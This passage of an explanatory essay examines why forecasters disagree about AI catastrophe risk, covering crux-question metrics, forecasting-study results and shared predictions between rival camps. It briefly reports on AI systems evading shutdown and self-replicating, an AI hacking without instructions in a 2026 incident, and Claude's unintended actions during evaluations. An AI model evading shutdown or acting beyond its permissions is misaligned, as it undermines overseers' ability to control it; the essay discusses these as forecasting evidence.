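D is a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The researchers divide the result by what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe was coming. This lets them compare a question's value to someone who starts at 20 per cent with its value to someone who starts near zero and has much less left to learn.

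In an invented example, Anna puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a danger sign will appear by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 27 per cent if it does and fall to 17 per cent if it doesn't. Ben puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and the chance of the sign at about 5 per cent. His estimate will rise to 0.6 per cent if the sign appears and fall to 0.095 per cent if it doesn't. By the formula, learning whether the sign appears is worth about 1.3 per cent as much as a perfect answer for Anna and 2.9 per cent as much for Ben.

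A second measure is how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people, on average. Anna and Ben start 19.9 percentage points apart. If the sign appears, the gap widens to 26.4 points, and if it doesn't, the gap narrows to 16.9. The researchers weight these two outcomes using a combined forecast that the sign will appear, the geometric mean of Anna's and Ben's odds, which gives about 13 per cent. The expected gap is then (0.13 × 26.4) + (0.87 × 16.9), or about 18.1 points, which is about 9 per cent smaller than the starting gap.

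### Why good evidence can drive people apart

Neither Anna nor Ben has made a mistake. Ben reacts more strongly to the danger sign, since his estimate rises fivefold and Anna's by about a third, but his estimate is still small because it started very small.

The gap between Anna's and Ben's estimates would widen even if they agreed on how strong the evidence was. If both accepted that a finding doubles the odds of catastrophe, Anna's estimate would rise from 20 to 33 per cent and Ben's from 0.12 to 0.24 per cent, widening the gap from about 20 percentage points to about 33.

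Measuring the gap as a ratio gives a different result. Anna's estimate starts at 167 times Ben's. The danger sign would reduce that to 45 times, and its absence would increase it to 179 times. Whether the data brought the estimates closer therefore depends on whether one compares them by subtracting or dividing. Someone who reports that a finding "polarised" two groups should say which measure they used.

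Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement doesn't rule this situation out, because Anna and Ben obviously don't start from identical prior beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that, under the theorem, rational people can't continue to disagree if they have identical priors and their current estimates are common knowledge among them, but the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

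Neither Anna nor Ben can expect the evidence to change their own estimate on average, so each thinks any convergence will come from the other. If Anna thought the evidence would lower her estimate on average, she ought to lower it now. She forecasts that the gap between them will hardly change, going from 19.9 points to 19.8. Ben forecasts that it will shrink to 17.4, because he expects the danger sign not to appear and Anna to lower her estimate as a result.

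People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall and four said it would stay the same. One of the concerned participants thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. A sceptic thought it might leave the world more exposed to disruption by AI. Both inferences are reasonable, and even perfect economic statistics wouldn't help anyone choose between them without a shared theory.

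### The best questions they found

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants then made forecasts on 33 of them, taking about ten minutes for each, and spent about an hour on each of four fuller questions. The table gives some of the results. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't have to be consistent with each other the way Anna's do.

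| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
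| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The METR question did most to bring the sides together. In two versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The researchers illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove about 5 per cent of the pair's disagreement, or 1.2 points. (That figure comes from a logarithmic measure of the gap. A plain average of the two outcomes gives a reduction of about one point.)

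So the best available question would leave about 95 per cent of the disagreement in place. Most of the small expected reduction comes from a "no", because years of progress without these abilities would reassure the concerned group. A "yes" would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought that answer very unlikely.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently believe there is more than a one in ten chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1 per cent. And if a single likely event could bring two people's estimates together, the prospect of it should already have brought them closer. Several surprises in a row might change people's estimates far more than any one of them would, but the study's participants considered only one question at a time.

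Some popular topics had no value to the median member of either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4 per cent a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are deployed, and whether AI would write published review articles and hit apps without help. Participants may have turned to side issues because each question had to resolve by 2030. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a similar problem in research on consciousness, where looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral points.

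Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. If the alignment researchers had halved their estimates, the median sceptic wouldn't have changed their own. One sceptic explained that the researchers reasoned so differently that their change of mind might not be a reason to follow them. This is close to what Weible would expect of coalitions, which listen to experts whose approach they already share. It also suggests that a finding's influence may depend as much on who accepts it as on what was found.

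### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but the one about mathematics looks settled. It covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900 and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Researchers at the study's funder were supposed to judge the result, but none appears to have published a ruling.

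Both groups had thought AI was unlikely to solve such a problem, and the concerned group had thought it less likely than the sceptics did. Yet by their own forecasts, the result should hardly change their estimates of the risk or help settle their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if AI solved such a problem than if it didn't, and the sceptics' median was 0.02 points higher.

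Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Hacking without instructions counted as seeking power, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to meet that condition. It is less clear that any developer has responded by trying to disable or destroy such a system. For example, Anthropic suspended internet access for its evaluations after Claude's unintended actions, which falls well short of destroying a model. The METR question also requires more than an incident, because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities.

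Nobody appears to have gone back to the 22 participants to ask whether they changed their estimates as they said they would. There are reasons to doubt that they did. The concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to affect their estimates much, but some of them then lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4. The answers also depended on how long people thought about them. Asked to suppose that AI had caused two escalating disasters, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 per cent after about ten minutes' thought, and at 17 per cent after about an hour on a fuller version of the question.

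The researchers found more agreement when they asked about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would lead to at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The sceptics gave 30 per cent. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics put most of it later. Both groups thought there was roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

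The sceptics expected such a long delay because they thought robots would lag behind software, a few important tasks would keep needing people, and society would hold back systems that were costly or dangerous. Their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group. Evidence about how quickly organisations hand real work and authority to AI might therefore be more relevant to the sceptics' view than another benchmark score.

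Lohn's questions about Belief and Plausibility would help show whether the sceptics' 0.12 per cent reflected strong evidence of safety or only a lack of evidence of danger.

### Does a good record earn trust?

If one group turns out to be right about 2030, people might reasonably trust it more about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute left open how much more in its 2024 summary of the study. The first evidence came from the larger 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute checked how well the 169 participants had done.

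Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
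| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', but they aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models probably lay behind all four. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2 or 4 to 1. If they were independent, the figure would be about 65 to 1, calculated by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios.

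By contrast, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they were a poor way to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

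The institute then compared each person's near-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, near-term accuracy gives little reason to trust either the worried or the unworried group's forecasts for the end of the century.

The AI results still matter for the sceptics' view of how soon dangerous systems will arrive. All eleven sceptics in the 2023 study came from this tournament, and people who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also have underestimated progress towards dangerous systems. But a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence against the sceptics' other arguments, that killing everyone is very hard and that society would respond to early warnings.

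More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

### Rivals who expect the same next few years

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, was written by people who had argued in public, whereas the forecasters had disagreed in private and under pseudonyms. Three *AI 2027* authors wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together. It began at the CSET workshop that July, where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

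Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade, but they disagree about whether it will. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for its arrival ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build such a system in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time.

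Events in 2026 have already tested some of their shared predictions. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, though only with the adapted setup.

They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the proofs of 2026 already make this look wrong, more than two years before that date. Someone could defend the prediction by stressing "independently", since people may have chosen the problems, and reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced when they attempted open-ended AI research in July. But it is hard to believe that they expected a year like this one when they wrote it.

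Other predictions are holding up or are too vague to check. The authors would not be surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight in 2029, and models still make mundane mistakes. They expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so". METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, but the essay doesn't say how large a speedup would count as dramatic.

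This agreement makes it less likely that the next few years will settle the dispute. An observation can favour one theory over another only if the theories give it different probabilities. If both camps expect high scores, clumsy agents and gradual adoption until 2029, observing these things will not favour either camp's view.

Surprising results are more useful than expected ones, because two people can share a best guess and still disagree about how wrong it might be. *AI 2027* called strong AGI by 2027 plausible, although earlier than its authors expected, so very fast progress surprises them less than it surprises Narayanan and Kapoor. The proofs of 2026 therefore favour *AI 2027* somewhat on the speed of progress, even though both sides made the same prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that a proof needs no feedback from the real world, and that they expect the delays to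 come from getting such feedback. Both sides said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish their two futures in advance.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on risk

The same essay lists policies that all its authors support. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine AI systems during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection. Governments should build up technical expertise and watch for a secret "intelligence explosion". Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. The authors also agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, which people who worry about catastrophe don't always say.

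Stix and Maas had already argued for this kind of bargain in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who can't agree on principles support a particular measure, each for their own reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Stix and Maas think these agreements make sense when a disagreement looks intractable for now and a practical problem is urgent.

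Stix and Maas wrote about a different pair of camps, people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. One of their examples is protection against opaque systems that shape what citizens see and think. The first group might want it to protect people from surveillance and manipulation today, while the second might want it because a future government could use such tools to lock in its own values permanently. As a historical precedent, they cite American scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists continued to agree largely on concrete policy goals, and Stix and Maas credit them with helping to bring about the arms control treaty of 1972.

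The joint essay supports the claim that camps can agree on measures without agreeing on risk. They can agree on a measure when their risk estimates fall on the same side of the threshold from the bridge example, *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose an audit rule would cause a loss (*F*) of 1 if the alarm were false and prevent a loss (*M*) of 1,999 if it were real. The threshold is 0.05 per cent, so Anna at 20 per cent and Ben at 0.12 per cent should both support the rule. If a long pause in AI development would lose 1 for every 19 it might save, the threshold is 5 per cent and only Anna should support it. This assumes that they put the same value on each outcome and that the measures work.

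The danger sign would not change either verdict, because Ben's estimate would stay far below 5 per cent and Anna's far above it. But with a threshold of 0.3 per cent, Ben would oppose a measure today and support it after the sign appeared. He and Anna would then agree on the policy for the first time, although their estimates would be further apart than ever. It may be more useful for a government to find out which results would move people's estimates across such a threshold than which would make their forecasts converge.

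Agreements of this kind are easiest to reach on measures that impose little burden, which someone with Anna's estimate may consider far too weak. Stix and Maas warn that an early bargain on one policy can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy, and that people may settle on principles so vague that nobody has to do anything. The joint essay is fairly specific about audits, but it doesn't say what should happen when a system fails one.

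No one from the pro-development camp helped write the essay, and Stix and Maas were writing about two groups that both wanted AI policy. They assume that the problem is urgent and admit that others might contest this, as the trade associations that fought New York's RAISE Act and its audits did. A measure that the risk-focused and normal-technology camps both support can still fail if a third camp expects much more harm from a false alarm.

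Finally, such agreements can break down as the technology changes. *AI 2027* expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, and holds that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI that has proved trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep helping and expect controlling AI to remain a human job. The agreement between the two sides therefore lasts until strong AGI is close, and they might disagree about when that is. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a model that looked like strong AGI in a laboratory would not yet meet their test.
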